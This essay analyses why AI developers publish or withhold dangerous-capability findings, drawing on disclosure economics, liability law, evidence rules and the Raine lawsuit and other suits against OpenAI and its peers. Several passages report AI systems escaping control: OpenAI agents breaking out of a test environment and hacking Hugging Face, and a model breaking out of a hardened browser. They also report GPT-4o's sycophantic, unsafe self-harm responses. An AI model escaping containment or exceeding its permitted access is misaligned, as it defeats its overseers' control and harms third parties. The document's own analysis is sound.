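*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) applies disclosure theory to an AI laboratory that finds verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability. If the laboratory issues a warning, defenders can protect themselves, for example by patching vulnerable software, but a rival may conclude that the laboratory is ahead and start its own next training run sooner. In the model, a more advanced laboratory is more reluctant to warn because it has a more valuable lead to lose.

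In Ding's numerical example, 70% of the laboratories that find such evidence are advanced. Issuing a warning is worth 4 to a laboratory, and the expense of checking and redacting the evidence varies from 0 to 12. If the rival speeds up, an advanced laboratory loses 3 and a less advanced one loses 1.

In equilibrium, 18% of advanced laboratories with evidence of danger issue a warning, compared with 28% of less advanced ones. The rival speeds up after 61% of warnings. If it always sped up, so many advanced laboratories would stay silent that most warnings would come from laboratories not worth chasing. If two laboratories have the same evidence and each would spend 3 on reporting it, the less advanced one publishes and the advanced one stays silent.

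Rewarding laboratories for reporting can increase the risk of an accident. When Ding raises the value of a warning from 4 to 7, a third of the advanced laboratories and half of the others report, but the rival now speeds up after every warning, and an accident is more likely than if nobody could issue warnings. A confidential channel to defenders works much better. If laboratories can use one alongside public warnings, with the value of a public warning back at 4, the rival speeds up after only 8% of public warnings, and the reduction in accident risk is more than six times as large.

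These figures depend on values that Ding chose for illustration. Ding also assumes that a warning contains no direct information about the laboratory's progress, but system cards contain a great deal of it. Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 also combined a warning about software vulnerabilities with benchmark results. When a rival can read the scores, it learns less from the warning, so a developer has less reason to withhold only the warning.

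In Ding's analysis, rewards and confidential channels can change how often the rival speeds up without changing what a warning implies about the progress of the laboratory that issued it. An observer who looked only at published warnings could therefore fail to notice that the race had sped up. Ding suggests comparing published warnings with confidential records of mandatory tests, held by an oversight body or an independent evaluator.

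### When outsiders do not know whether a firm tested

In 1985, Ronald Dye gave a different explanation for silence. Even if publishing costs nothing, a firm with a bad result can stay silent and pass for a firm that has no result.

Suppose quality is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and buyers think there is a 50% chance that a firm has tested its product. Untested firms have an average quality of 0.5. Tested firms stay silent if their quality is below some point t, and these firms average t/2. Buyers can't tell the two groups apart, so they value a silent firm at the weighted average, (0.5 + t²/2) / (1 + t). A tested firm with quality t is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent when this value equals t. That gives t² + 2t − 1 = 0, or t ≈ 0.41, so tested firms with quality below 0.41 stay silent.

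In this example, about 71% of firms are silent, but only 29% of the silent firms are hiding a bad result. The rest were never tested, so a reader who accused a silent firm of hiding something would usually be wrong. Buyers undervalue the untested firms, at 0.41 when their true average is 0.5.

If q is the chance that a firm has not tested, tested firms can stay silent when their results fall below a threshold of √q / (1 + √q). Even when buyers are 90% sure that a firm tested, it can stay silent if its results are in the worst 24%. Bertomeu and colleagues give an equation that combines doubt about whether a firm tested with a fixed disclosure cost. With both present, more than half of the tested firms stay silent.

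| Disclosure cost | Chance that the firm tested | Tested firms stay silent below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 100% | 0.20 |
| 0 | 99% | 0.09 |
| 0 | 90% | 0.24 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.41 |
| 0.1 | 50% | 0.52 |

Few people doubt that the leading AI developers run some dangerous-capability tests. Their safety frameworks promise such tests, and *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) lists European, Californian and New York rules that require them to report on severe risks. But outsiders rarely know whether a developer ran an uplift trial, tested a version of the model without safety training, or repeated a hacking test with better tools. A developer that published everything about its benchmarks could still conceal a bad uplift trial, because most developers have never reported running one.

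An outside evaluator could reduce this doubt without revealing the result. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes an arrangement in which evaluators announce that they reviewed a developer, and give the purpose and dates, but publish no findings. The developer would then find it harder to pass as one that had never tested. The announcement would work best if it named the kind of test, because a general notice of a "safety review" leaves doubt about whether any particular test was run.

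### Duties to publish can discourage testing

A law that required developers to publish every result might lead them to run fewer tests. Dranove and Jin credit the general argument about mandatory disclosure to Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite (1985) and Steven Shavell (1994). For example, a drug company that must publish everything it finds about side effects may run fewer studies of them.

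In Dye's example, testing benefits a firm when publication is voluntary because the firm can publish a good result and hide a bad one. Buyers value a silent firm at 0.41, and 59% of results are better than that, by 0.29 on average, so a test is worth about 0.17 to the firm. If the law instead requires firms to publish every result, and buyers trust that they obey, silence means only that the firm has not tested, and buyers value it at 0.5. A firm that tests also gets 0.5 on average, because it has to publish bad results along with good ones, so the test is worth nothing to it.

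Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, analyse the problem more fully. In their model, firms have some reason to test even under mandatory disclosure, because knowing a product's risk helps them price it, but they test less than they would under voluntary disclosure. Mandatory disclosure benefits society by informing buyers of the bad results firms find, but society loses the good results that firms would have found and published if they had tested more. Polinsky and Shavell prove that either effect can be larger, so in their model neither rule is always better.

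Dahm, González and Porteiro (2017), in *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, find that closer monitoring makes firms report less selectively but also look for less information. The best policy may therefore tolerate some selective reporting.

The objection would disappear if a regulator could also decide what firms test, but such rules tend to be incomplete. In one of Polinsky and Shavell's examples, US manufacturers must test bicycle brakes with a 150-pound rider but not with a heavier one. A complete rule would be even harder to write for AI. A regulator can require a test of hacking ability, but a developer that would rather not find the capability can put little effort into eliciting it.

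AI developers also need to test their models to improve and sell them, whether or not they publish the results. A hacking benchmark is useful for this as well as for safety, but an uplift trial with novices is expensive and has much less commercial use. A duty to publish is therefore more likely to discourage uplift trials than benchmarks, although readers would learn more about the danger from uplift trials.

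### Liability for known dangers

Lawsuits can discourage testing even if the developer never has to publish anything. This happens under knowledge-dependent liability, where a defendant's legal responsibility grows with what it knew about the danger. If a test reveals a danger, the developer may have to either fix it or be held liable for harm that it probably would not have had to pay for without the test.

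Suppose a new AI model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. A dangerous model will cause harm of 100 unless the developer installs safeguards, which cost 20 and prevent all the harm. A court will always hold the developer liable if the developer knew of the danger and did nothing, but only one time in ten if the developer never tested the model.

If the developer doesn't test, the expected harm is 10 and the developer expects to pay a tenth of it, which is 1. If it tests, it has a 10% chance of finding the danger and spending 20 on safeguards, so it expects to pay 2 plus the price of the test. It therefore prefers not to test, even if the test is free. Society is worse off as a result, because an expected 2 spent on safeguards would have prevented an expected harm of 10.

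Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm whether or not it knew of the danger. Not testing therefore costs it 10, so it tests whenever the test costs less than 8. Society should also be willing to pay up to 8 for the test. The result changes if the developer cannot afford to pay for all the harm.

| Liability of an untested developer | Cost of not testing | Cost of testing, without the price of the test | Most the developer would pay for the test |
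|---|---|---|---|
| One time in ten | 1 | 2 | Nothing |
| Half of the time | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Always (strict liability) | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Always, but it can pay only 30 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The cost of the test includes any delay it causes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that developers that delay a model for more testing risk losing market share to less cautious competitors. A liability rule that makes an afternoon's test clearly worthwhile may therefore be too weak to justify a test that takes a month. The report also notes that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harm is hard to trace to its source. In the example, if victims could trace the harm to the developer only half the time, strict liability would produce the figures in the second row.

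Economists disagree about how much it matters that AI developers may be unable to pay for the harm they cause. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that this problem has received too much attention, because $20 billion is not very large compared with the assets of most leading developers, and because the standard theory assumes that a firm cares only about the money it has now. That argument is reasonable for a large accident, but an engineered pandemic could cause far more harm than any company could pay for.

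In *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014) show that insurance can also make staying uninformed more attractive, because an uninformed firm can insure both against the accident and against turning out to be one of the dangerous firms. They conclude that liability may then give firms too little reason to learn about the risks they create.

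#### Courts that penalise ignorance

The bad outcome in the example depends on courts being lenient with developers that don't test. If the test is free, the developer will run it once its chance of being held liable without testing rises above 20%. If the test costs 3, that chance has to rise above 50%. A court can raise it that high by treating the failure to test as careless in itself.

Shavell studied this possibility in 1992. According to Bajtelsmit and Thistle's summary, he found that strict liability leads firms to gather the right amount of information. Under negligence, a firm pays only if it was careless, and the effect depends on whether courts judge only the firm's precautions or also its decision whether to become informed. In related work, Shavell and Louis Kaplow argued that negligence can lead to too much investigation. A firm that finds out what care the law requires and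 takes it escapes liability for any harm that still happens, so the information is worth more to the firm than to society.

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that US courts can hold a company to reasonable practice even when the rest of its industry does less. It cites a 1932 case that a tugboat owner lost for not having a working radio receiver. Most tugboats had none, but a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo. A court that applied this reasoning to testing would ask whether the test cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. However, the case concerned missing equipment, so it doesn't establish how a court would treat an AI developer that never ran a bioweapons test.

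Kierans and colleagues also argue that thorough documentation lowers a responsible developer's liability. This is consistent with the example, in which knowledge is a burden, because the effect of knowledge depends on what the developer does with it. A developer that tests and installs the safeguards bears their expected cost but pays nothing to victims, and its records help to prove that it took care. The worst outcome for a developer is to test, find a danger and do nothing, and then have the records come out.

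A developer that has already tested for commercial reasons can either add safeguards or conceal the finding. Safeguards cost it 20. If the finding stays hidden, a court treats the developer as if it had not tested and holds it liable one time in ten. On these numbers, concealment is cheaper only if the chance of exposure is below about 11%. The chance that a court or a whistleblower will expose a finding therefore affects both whether a developer acts on it and whether it publishes it.

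If a developer has already added safeguards to a model as a precaution, a test can no longer reveal a need to spend 20 on them, so knowledge-dependent liability gives the developer no reason to avoid testing. But the developer also has less reason to pay for a test, which fits Anthropic's remark about spending less time on such questions. It may therefore lose interest in the result even if it has nothing to hide.

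### Outside testers and repeated releases

Most of these theories describe a firm that tests a product once, with a test it did not design, whereas AI developers test their models repeatedly and design the tests themselves.

Developers write many of their own tests and choose the thresholds. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) finds that when sellers choose the test, simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate the market. A statement that a model has or has not reached a capability threshold is a pass/fail result. A report that gives only this result fits the theory well, but OpenAI and Anthropic also publish many of the underlying scores, which is more than the theory predicts.

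Outside testers limit a developer's control over what people know about its models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that outside testers are essential because a developer can be transparent only about what it has found out, and notes that they need access to the model and the developer's permission to conduct risk assessments. Once a model is on sale, researchers can test the public version, but usually only with the safeguards on. Developers therefore still have the most control over what people know about their models' capabilities without safeguards.

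Outside testing also only partly solves the problem of a developer's reluctance to test. In the liability example, suppose that an outsider is certain to find any danger and report it before it causes harm. A developer that hasn't tested then has to install safeguards 10% of the time, at an expected cost of 2. If it had run the test itself, it would have the same expected safeguard cost and would also have to pay for the test. The public is warned, but the developer has no new reason to test. It would have a new reason if adding safeguards cost much more after release than before.

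Repeated releases create pressure both to publish and to withhold. Dranove and Jin cite work by Michael Grubb on sellers that withhold a good result because they fear having to publish a worse one later. AI developers have more reason for this fear than most sellers, since each new model tends to be more capable than the last. A developer that publishes a reassuringly low virology score this year should expect a higher one next year, and readers will notice if the developer leaves it out.

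The same expectation makes it hard for a developer to stop publishing results once it has started. OpenAI has published the same kinds of biology scores for several models, so if one of them disappeared, readers would have no reason to think that OpenAI hadn't run the test. The company has said it may drop two of these tests as saturated, and readers can judge that explanation because they have already seen Astra's scores on both.

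## How a published finding is used as evidence in court

In the liability examples above, a developer that knew of a danger and did nothing always had to pay, but in a real court the plaintiff has to prove that the developer knew. A published finding is about the easiest way to prove this, because the developer wrote and dated it under its own name. American lawyers already quote system cards and safety posts in lawsuits over chatbots, although no court appears to have ruled yet on what such a quotation proves.

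### From system card to jury

Suppose a system card contains the sentence "The model gives novices substantial help with step X", and a year later someone uses the model in an attack. The victims' lawyers would first quote the sentence in their complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit. The rules of evidence don't apply at that stage. If the developer asks the judge to dismiss the case, the judge generally assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides whether they would amount to a legal claim. An allegation that the developer knew of the danger is much harder to dismiss as speculation when a dated quotation supports it.

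A sentence from a published finding can be used at trial only if the rule against hearsay allows it. Hearsay is a statement made outside court that a party offers as proof of what it asserts. Courts normally exclude it because nobody can cross-examine the person who made it. That reason has little force when the opposing party made the statement, since that party is in court and can explain it. Federal Rule of Evidence 801(d)(2) therefore lets a party use its opponent's own statements against it, and section 1220 of the California Evidence Code has the same effect. Lawyers call such a statement an admission, but it doesn't have to concede anything, so a developer's boast about its model's skill in biology qualifies.

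The court must also decide whose words count as the company's. A system card clearly counts, since the company publishes it under its own name. In federal court, an employee's remark counts against the company if the employee made it while still employed and it concerned a matter within the job. The stricter California rule generally requires that the company authorised the person to speak for it. Criticism that a researcher posts after resigning fails both tests, so it may look damaging in a complaint but never reach the jury unless the researcher testifies.

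The sentence about step X must also be relevant, which it easily is if the attacker needed help with that step. The developer's better objection is unfair prejudice. Under Federal Rule 403 and California's section 352, a judge can exclude relevant evidence if the risk of misleading or inflaming the jury substantially outweighs its value as proof. A developer would argue that jurors who hear "biological weapon" will stop listening to the rest, and that the test used a version of the model without the safeguards that customers get. Judges often deal with such problems by admitting the evidence and telling jurors how they may use it. A judge could well exclude a score from a test of nuclear knowledge in a case about a pathogen, because it would add little.

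The developer can insist that the jury also see the passages needed to put the sentence in context, such as the hedges and the description of the safeguards. It can also contradict its own card, since an admission of this kind is only evidence and does not bind the company. But the rule on opponents' statements covers only statements offered by the other side. If the developer wants to prove that its safeguards stopped 99% of attacks, it generally can't use the figure in its own card, because that would be hearsay. It has to call a witness whom the other side can cross-examine.

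### What the sentence helps to prove

The same sentence can support several parts of a plaintiff's case, and it proves some of them much better than others.

| What the plaintiff has to prove | How the sentence about step X helps | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Notice: the developer knew of the danger | It knew by the date of the card at the latest | Whether it knew early enough to act |
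| Foreseeability: a reasonable company would have expected this kind of harm | The developer tested for this misuse, so it had thought of it | That the attack was of the kind it tested for |
| Failure to warn | There was a known risk to warn about | That a warning would have changed what happened |
| Defective design | It adds to the risks that the court weighs against the benefits | That the model as released, with its safeguards, was defective |
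| Conscious disregard, for punitive damages | The developer released the model despite knowing of the danger | That its leaders knowingly did too little about it |

When a court considers whether a harm was foreseeable, the fact that the developer tested for it matters more than the result. A developer that tests whether its model will help with self-harm has plainly considered that people might use it that way, even if the model passes. This makes it harder for the developer to argue later that nobody could have foreseen such use.

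California has two tests for defective design. A product fails the first if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the second, once a plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. A dangerous-capability finding is most useful to plaintiffs under the second test, because the developer's own figures are evidence of the risks. Both tests apply only to products, and whether an AI model is a product is not settled.

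Punitive damages, which punish a defendant on top of compensating the victim, are harder to get. In California, a plaintiff needs clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and malice includes a wilful and conscious disregard for other people's safety. If the defendant is a company, the plaintiff must also connect that state of mind to an officer, director or managing agent. A card that the company published on the day of release suggests that the people who approved the release knew about the danger. The same card usually describes the safeguards, which is evidence that they did not disregard it.

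Classifying a model as one that "meets the threshold" is strong evidence that the developer knew of the danger. A finding that the developer only "cannot rule out" that the model meets it may be enough to argue that the developer should have taken precautions or investigated further, but it is a weaker basis for punitive damages, particularly if the developer installed the safeguards anyway.

### The GPT-5 system card in *Raine v. OpenAI*

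The clearest example so far concerns self-harm rather than weapons. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, which then ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o model. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August. Their *First Amended Complaint* (2025) quotes the system card that OpenAI published for a later model, GPT-5, nearly four months after Adam's death.

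According to the Raines, the card suggested for the first time that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o on single harmful requests, recording one answer to each. GPT-4o scored 100% on self-harm instructions under this method, but 73.5% when OpenAI tested it in conversations with several turns, as people use it. The Raines argue that OpenAI had created an illusion of perfect scores and "actively concealed" the danger. Tech Policy Press, a news site on technology and democracy, noted that this alleged defect became apparent only when OpenAI published the card.

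The comparison is better evidence of a defect than of concealment. It concerns the model Adam Raine used and the kind of conversation he had with it, though a score on test conversations doesn't measure how often ChatGPT failed real users. But if OpenAI first ran the longer test while preparing GPT-5, it may not have known the lower score in April. That would support a charge of careless testing and weaken the charge that OpenAI hid what it had found. Settling this requires the date of the test, which the card does not give.

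On August 26, 2025, the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a blog post that gave them better evidence of what the company knew. OpenAI wrote that it had "learned over time" that its safeguards can be less reliable in long conversations, and that parts of the model's safety training "may degrade". The Raines call this an admission that OpenAI had known of the flaw and kept the product on sale. However, "over time" could refer to the months before the death or after it.

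The Raines also use OpenAI's reassuring publications. To argue that OpenAI could have stepped in, they cite documentation in which it put the accuracy of its self-harm detection at up to 99.8%, and point out that its systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages without ending a conversation. They also compare successive versions of OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave, which the public can do only because OpenAI published them. Under the 2022 version, the model was supposed to refuse self-harm content, while under the May 2024 version it was not supposed to "change or quit the conversation".

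Plaintiffs can use an opponent's statement without accepting all of it. Later in the same complaint, the Raines dismiss OpenAI's explanation that its safeguards weaken in long conversations as "a distraction" from what they see as the real fault, the removal of the refusal rule. A developer that admits to a modest flaw should therefore expect its opponents to use the admission and allege a more serious flaw as well.

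OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that, in its answer, OpenAI said the chatbot directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown serious risk factors for years before he used it. TechSpot quotes OpenAI as also arguing that the harm came from "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". The claim that the use was unforeseeable is hard to reconcile with a test category for self-harm instructions. The other terms are compatible with such a category, since a company can foresee a misuse and still forbid it.

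Later complaints also reuse quotations from earlier ones. The Raines quote OpenAI's statement that GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous", and Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) presents the same words as an admission. The nonprofit filed three more cases in October 2026 and expects them to join a group of ChatGPT cases that a San Francisco court is handling together (Tech Justice Law, 2026). A ruling there on OpenAI's publications could therefore affect many families at once.

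Courts have not yet decided how much weight a quotation from a published finding should carry as evidence. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that in a similar case against the chatbot company Character.AI, a judge let most of the family's claims proceed and rejected the argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. That ruling helps plaintiffs reach the stage at which such a quotation would matter.

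### Improvements made after the harm

When a company fixes a product after an accident, the fix can look like an admission that the product was unsafe. To avoid discouraging repairs, Federal Rule of Evidence 407 bars plaintiffs from using a later safety measure to prove negligence, other culpable conduct, a defect in a product or its design, or the need for a warning. Plaintiffs can still use the measure for other purposes, such as contradicting a witness, or showing that a precaution was feasible if the company disputes it.

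California protects companies less. Section 1151 of its Evidence Code excludes evidence of later safety measures only when a plaintiff offers it to prove negligence or culpable conduct. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), a man injured in a vehicle accident blamed the vehicle's aluminium gearbox housing, and the manufacturer had since switched to a stronger metal. The California Supreme Court let the jury hear about the change because the claim was for strict liability, which doesn't require proof of fault. The court thought a mass producer was unlikely to leave a defect in place and risk many more lawsuits just to keep one improvement out of evidence.

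This difference matters in the Raine case, which is in a California court and includes a strict liability claim for defective design. Fortune (2025) reported that an OpenAI blog post described GPT-5 as significant progress in reducing sycophancy and emotional reliance. OpenAI also added parental controls after the lawsuit. Under *Ault*, the Raines could offer both changes as evidence that GPT-4o's design was defective, but not that OpenAI was negligent. In federal court, Rule 407 would normally exclude them for either purpose. So far, the Raines have attacked the parental controls as cosmetic, which is hard to reconcile with using them as proof that a safer design was available.

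The protection covers only measures that come after the injury. AI developers change their products so often that the same announcement can come after one person's injury and before another's. OpenAI released GPT-5 and described its improvements after Adam Raine's death, but before any injury that GPT-4o caused in the autumn of 2025. A plaintiff injured that autumn could use the description to show that OpenAI knew of GPT-4o's weakness and had a better model ready.

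#### Tests and incident reports

Some courts treat investigations differently from repairs, because a test may lead to a safety measure but would not by itself have prevented the accident. In *Rocky Mountain Helicopters v. Bell Helicopters* (1986), a federal appeals court allowed evidence from stress tests that the manufacturer had run on a part after a crash. In *Prentiss & Carlisle v. Koehring-Waterous* (1992), another took the same approach to an engineering report on a fire. In *Maddox v. City of Los Angeles* (1986), however, a federal appeals court treated a police department's internal investigation and the discipline that followed as remedial measures, and excluded evidence of them.

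Under the more common approach, a developer that finds a weakness after an incident gets protection only for the fix, not for the test that found the weakness. A system card usually describes both. A judge could let the jury see GPT-4o's 73.5% and remove the passages on how OpenAI improved the next model, but jurors would then see the developer's worst figure without the improvements that followed. A developer that thinks it may be sued therefore has a reason to announce its improvements and leave out the measurements behind them.

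Officials have already used a developer's incident report against it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. In an August letter to OpenAI on behalf of several states, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) quoted the company's own statement that the agents had been running "without production classifiers", the filters that block high-risk cyber activity for ordinary users. The letter also quotes a commentator who called this "a lot of words for 'no guardrails,' essentially". Developers routinely switch off such filters for capability tests, but the test environment then has to contain the agents, and this one did not. OpenAI's openness about the filters helped the officials argue that the agents had essentially no guardrails.

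### When the reassurance is the evidence

A plaintiff who sues for deception needs a statement that misled people, and a dangerous-capability finding is rarely such a statement. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026, for deceptive trade practices and for creating a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with public health or safety. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) treats OpenAI's safety publications as advertising. Its chapter on how OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as trustworthy quotes the company's web page on safety and alignment, where OpenAI calls safety "core to our mission". The state also accuses OpenAI of suppressing internal warnings, according to Fortune (2026). EPIC, a privacy group, reports that the state is seeking an order to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe, among other orders.

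Eight more states filed their own suits on October 14, 2026. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that they accuse OpenAI of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety and failing to adequately disclose known risks. The states want penalties, damages and changes to the product, and some want limits on self-improving models. OpenAI replied that it had added parental controls and other protections for young users and would keep working with experts and the states. The article does not mention any quotation from a system card. But to show that OpenAI hid "known risks", a state has to prove what OpenAI knew, and the company's published test results would be an obvious first source of evidence.

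A published warning can help either side in a case about misleading advertising. If a developer calls its product safe in an advertisement and reports a serious weakness on page 40 of a system card, the state can use the card to argue that the developer knew the advertisement was misleading. The developer can answer that it hid nothing. A judge or jury would then have to decide whether ordinary customers could have been expected to find the warning. The developer can avoid the contradiction by toning down the advertisement, which costs sales, or by leaving the finding out of the card, which exposes it to a charge of concealment if the finding becomes public.

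### The complaint of November 12, 2026

In November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco. A former attorney general of New Jersey filed Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* for the groups. The complaint begins with recent incidents, then cites the companies' own warnings. The plaintiffs write that the defendants "tell us" their technology poses catastrophic risks, and that "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." All the complaint's claims are allegations, and no court had ruled on them when the suit was reported.

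The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful. Two are recursive self-improvement and developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. The other three are deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, systems that hack other people's computers, and systems that can escape their developers' control. To prove a practice unlawful, a plaintiff normally has to point to another law that it breaks. This is easier for hacking than for building a very capable model, which no general statute forbids.

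The plaintiffs also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, which could fill part of that gap. However, Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits* reports that a California appeals court refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four school districts over social media's effects on children. That case involved different plaintiffs and a different kind of harm, so it does not decide the nonprofits' case, but it suggests that their nuisance claim could also fail.

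The nonprofits are seeking a court order rather than damages. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), the order would bar the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best on the day of filing. The nonprofits also want to stop AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable ones. To sue under the Unfair Competition Law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property. One of the groups, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, says it shifted resources from other work to deal with AI risks, and the California Supreme Court has accepted this kind of loss from an organisation before. A judge, not a jury, decides claims under this law, so the danger of inflaming jurors matters less than in a claim for damages.

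Some of the companies' statements would work much better as evidence than others. The suit is in state court, so California's stricter rule on who can speak for a company applies.

| Statement quoted in the complaint | Who made it, and when | Value as the company's own admission |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman machine intelligence is probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence | Altman, February 2015 | Weak: OpenAI did not yet exist |
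| Developing AI is like "summoning the demon" | Elon Musk, head of SpaceX, 2014 | Weak: he was hardly speaking for SpaceX about AI |
| General AI could cause harms that "permanently destroy humanity" | Google DeepMind paper, 2025 | Fair, if Google authorised the paper |
| A 25% risk that AI's future goes "really, really badly" | Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, 2025 | Good: he speaks for the company on its main business |
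| The insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident | Anthropic, securities filing, November 10, 2026 | Strong: the company's own formal statement |

Anthropic made the last of these statements two days before the suit, in an amendment to the registration statement for its share offering. It wrote that insurers might not be able to underwrite "the scale of harm that could result from a catastrophic AI-related incident". A court could easily attribute those words to Anthropic, but they concern how large the harm could be, not how likely it is. A nuclear operator could write something similar without conceding that its plant is unsafe. Amodei's 25% does concern likelihood, but it covers the future of AI as a whole, so it is poor evidence that any particular Anthropic model is dangerous.

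A dangerous-capability finding is much more specific than any of these statements. OpenAI's description of how Astra broke out of a hardened browser concerns one model and a test that others can examine. If the nonprofits have to prove that current systems threaten public safety, such findings will help them more than a remark from 2015.

Publishing less does not appear to keep a developer out of court. The suit names Meta and SpaceX alongside OpenAI and Anthropic, although Meta and xAI published much less about their 2025 models. The plaintiffs quote Musk's speeches and a statement by Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, about cybersecurity and biological risks. To stay out of a complaint like this one, a company would have had to limit what its chief executive said in public as well as what it included in its system cards.

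No defendant had filed an answer by November 13. *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, says that Meta declined to comment and the other companies did not immediately respond. It also says that OpenAI paused training its most capable models after Florida asked a judge in September to bar the company from developing new ones without outside oversight. If OpenAI argued that it can't stop development, the plaintiffs could cite that pause as evidence against the claim.

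### What a developer can answer

Publication can also help a developer in court. If customers sue because nobody told them about a weakness, the developer can offer the system card as evidence that it did. This doesn't raise a hearsay problem, because the card is offered to show that the developer gave a warning, not that every figure in it was right. The strength of this defense depends on who was harmed. A company that buys access to a model and has security staff to read the card can't easily claim it was surprised. A teenager with a free account is unlikely to have seen the card, and the victims of a biological attack could not have acted on the information even if they had seen it.

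The card and the records behind it can show that the developer took reasonable care, which is why Kierans and colleagues argue for thorough documentation. These documents can also counter a charge of concealment. If OpenAI had published GPT-4o's 73.5% when it released the model in 2024, the Raines would have had much stronger proof that it knew of the weakness, but they could hardly have accused it of hiding it. A developer that is confident in its safeguards should usually prefer to publish despite providing such proof, but publication mainly helps the other side if the developer found a danger and did little about it.

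Leaving the finding out of the card also gives the developer only limited protection. The plaintiff has to prove what the developer knew, and can do so with an internal report as well as with a published one, if they can obtain it through discovery. But withholding the finding can leave the plaintiff without enough facts to bring a convincing case in the first place. The Raines added the comparison of GPT-4o's scores to their case because OpenAI had published it.

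A dangerous capability is not in itself a defect. A security company would pay for Astra's ability to find unknown flaws in software, and the knowledge that lets a model explain why a virus culture failed also helps vaccine makers. A plaintiff has to show that something was wrong with the product as the developer released it, such as safeguards that were too easy to get around. Test results with safeguards on may therefore matter more at trial than the more alarming results with them off.

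The plaintiff must also prove causation, and in a case of deliberate misuse the developer will blame the attacker. OpenAI makes a related argument in a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. A finding that the model helps novices with step X would weaken a general claim of ignorance, but it would not show that OpenAI knew about any particular attacker.

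Even if the attacker used the model, the plaintiff has to show that its help made a difference. A high score on a virology test is weak evidence of this, because the attacker might have found the same information in a textbook. An uplift trial would be far more useful to the plaintiff because it measures that difference directly. This gives developers who fear lawsuits another reason not to run such a trial.

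## How courts obtain findings that were never published

A developer that leaves a finding out of its system card still has test logs, draft reports and employees who remember the result. A plaintiff can get at all of these through discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side can compel the other to hand over documents and answer questions under oath. To reach discovery, the plaintiff usually needs enough facts to survive a motion to dismiss. The developer can then object that a request is too broad, claim that a document is privileged, or ask the judge to keep it confidential. Ordinary test results are hard to withhold on grounds of breadth or privilege, and a confidentiality order keeps them from the public, but the plaintiff still sees them.

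### Preserving and requesting the records

A company has to preserve relevant records as soon as it reasonably expects a lawsuit, which may be well before anyone files one. Its lawyers then send employees a litigation hold, a notice to stop deleting such records. Suppose a developer has an unpublished internal report in which its testers found that a model gives novices substantial help with a dangerous task. The developer could normally delete the report under an ordinary retention policy if it didn't expect a lawsuit or investigation. Once it hears of an attack in which its model played a part, it has to keep the report.

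A preservation duty can be very broad. In the copyright case that the New York Times and other news organisations brought against OpenAI, Magistrate Judge Wang refused to reconsider an order that the company keep all the ChatGPT output it would otherwise delete (*In re Open AI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*, 2025). According to Law360, OpenAI said that full compliance would require "a massive project" to rebuild parts of its data infrastructure. Test results take up far less space than customers' conversations, so a developer could hardly make the same complaint about preserving its evaluations.

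The plaintiff then sends the developer written requests. In the case about step X, a careful lawyer would ask for the raw scores, every draft of the report, the results from versions without safeguards, and any messages about whether to publish. Under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26, requests must be proportionate and seek material relevant to a claim or defense. Judges consider how much is at stake, how much the material would help resolve the dispute, whether the plaintiff could get it elsewhere, and what it would cost to produce. The report about step X easily meets both requirements because it concerns the central question, only the developer has it, and copying it costs almost nothing.

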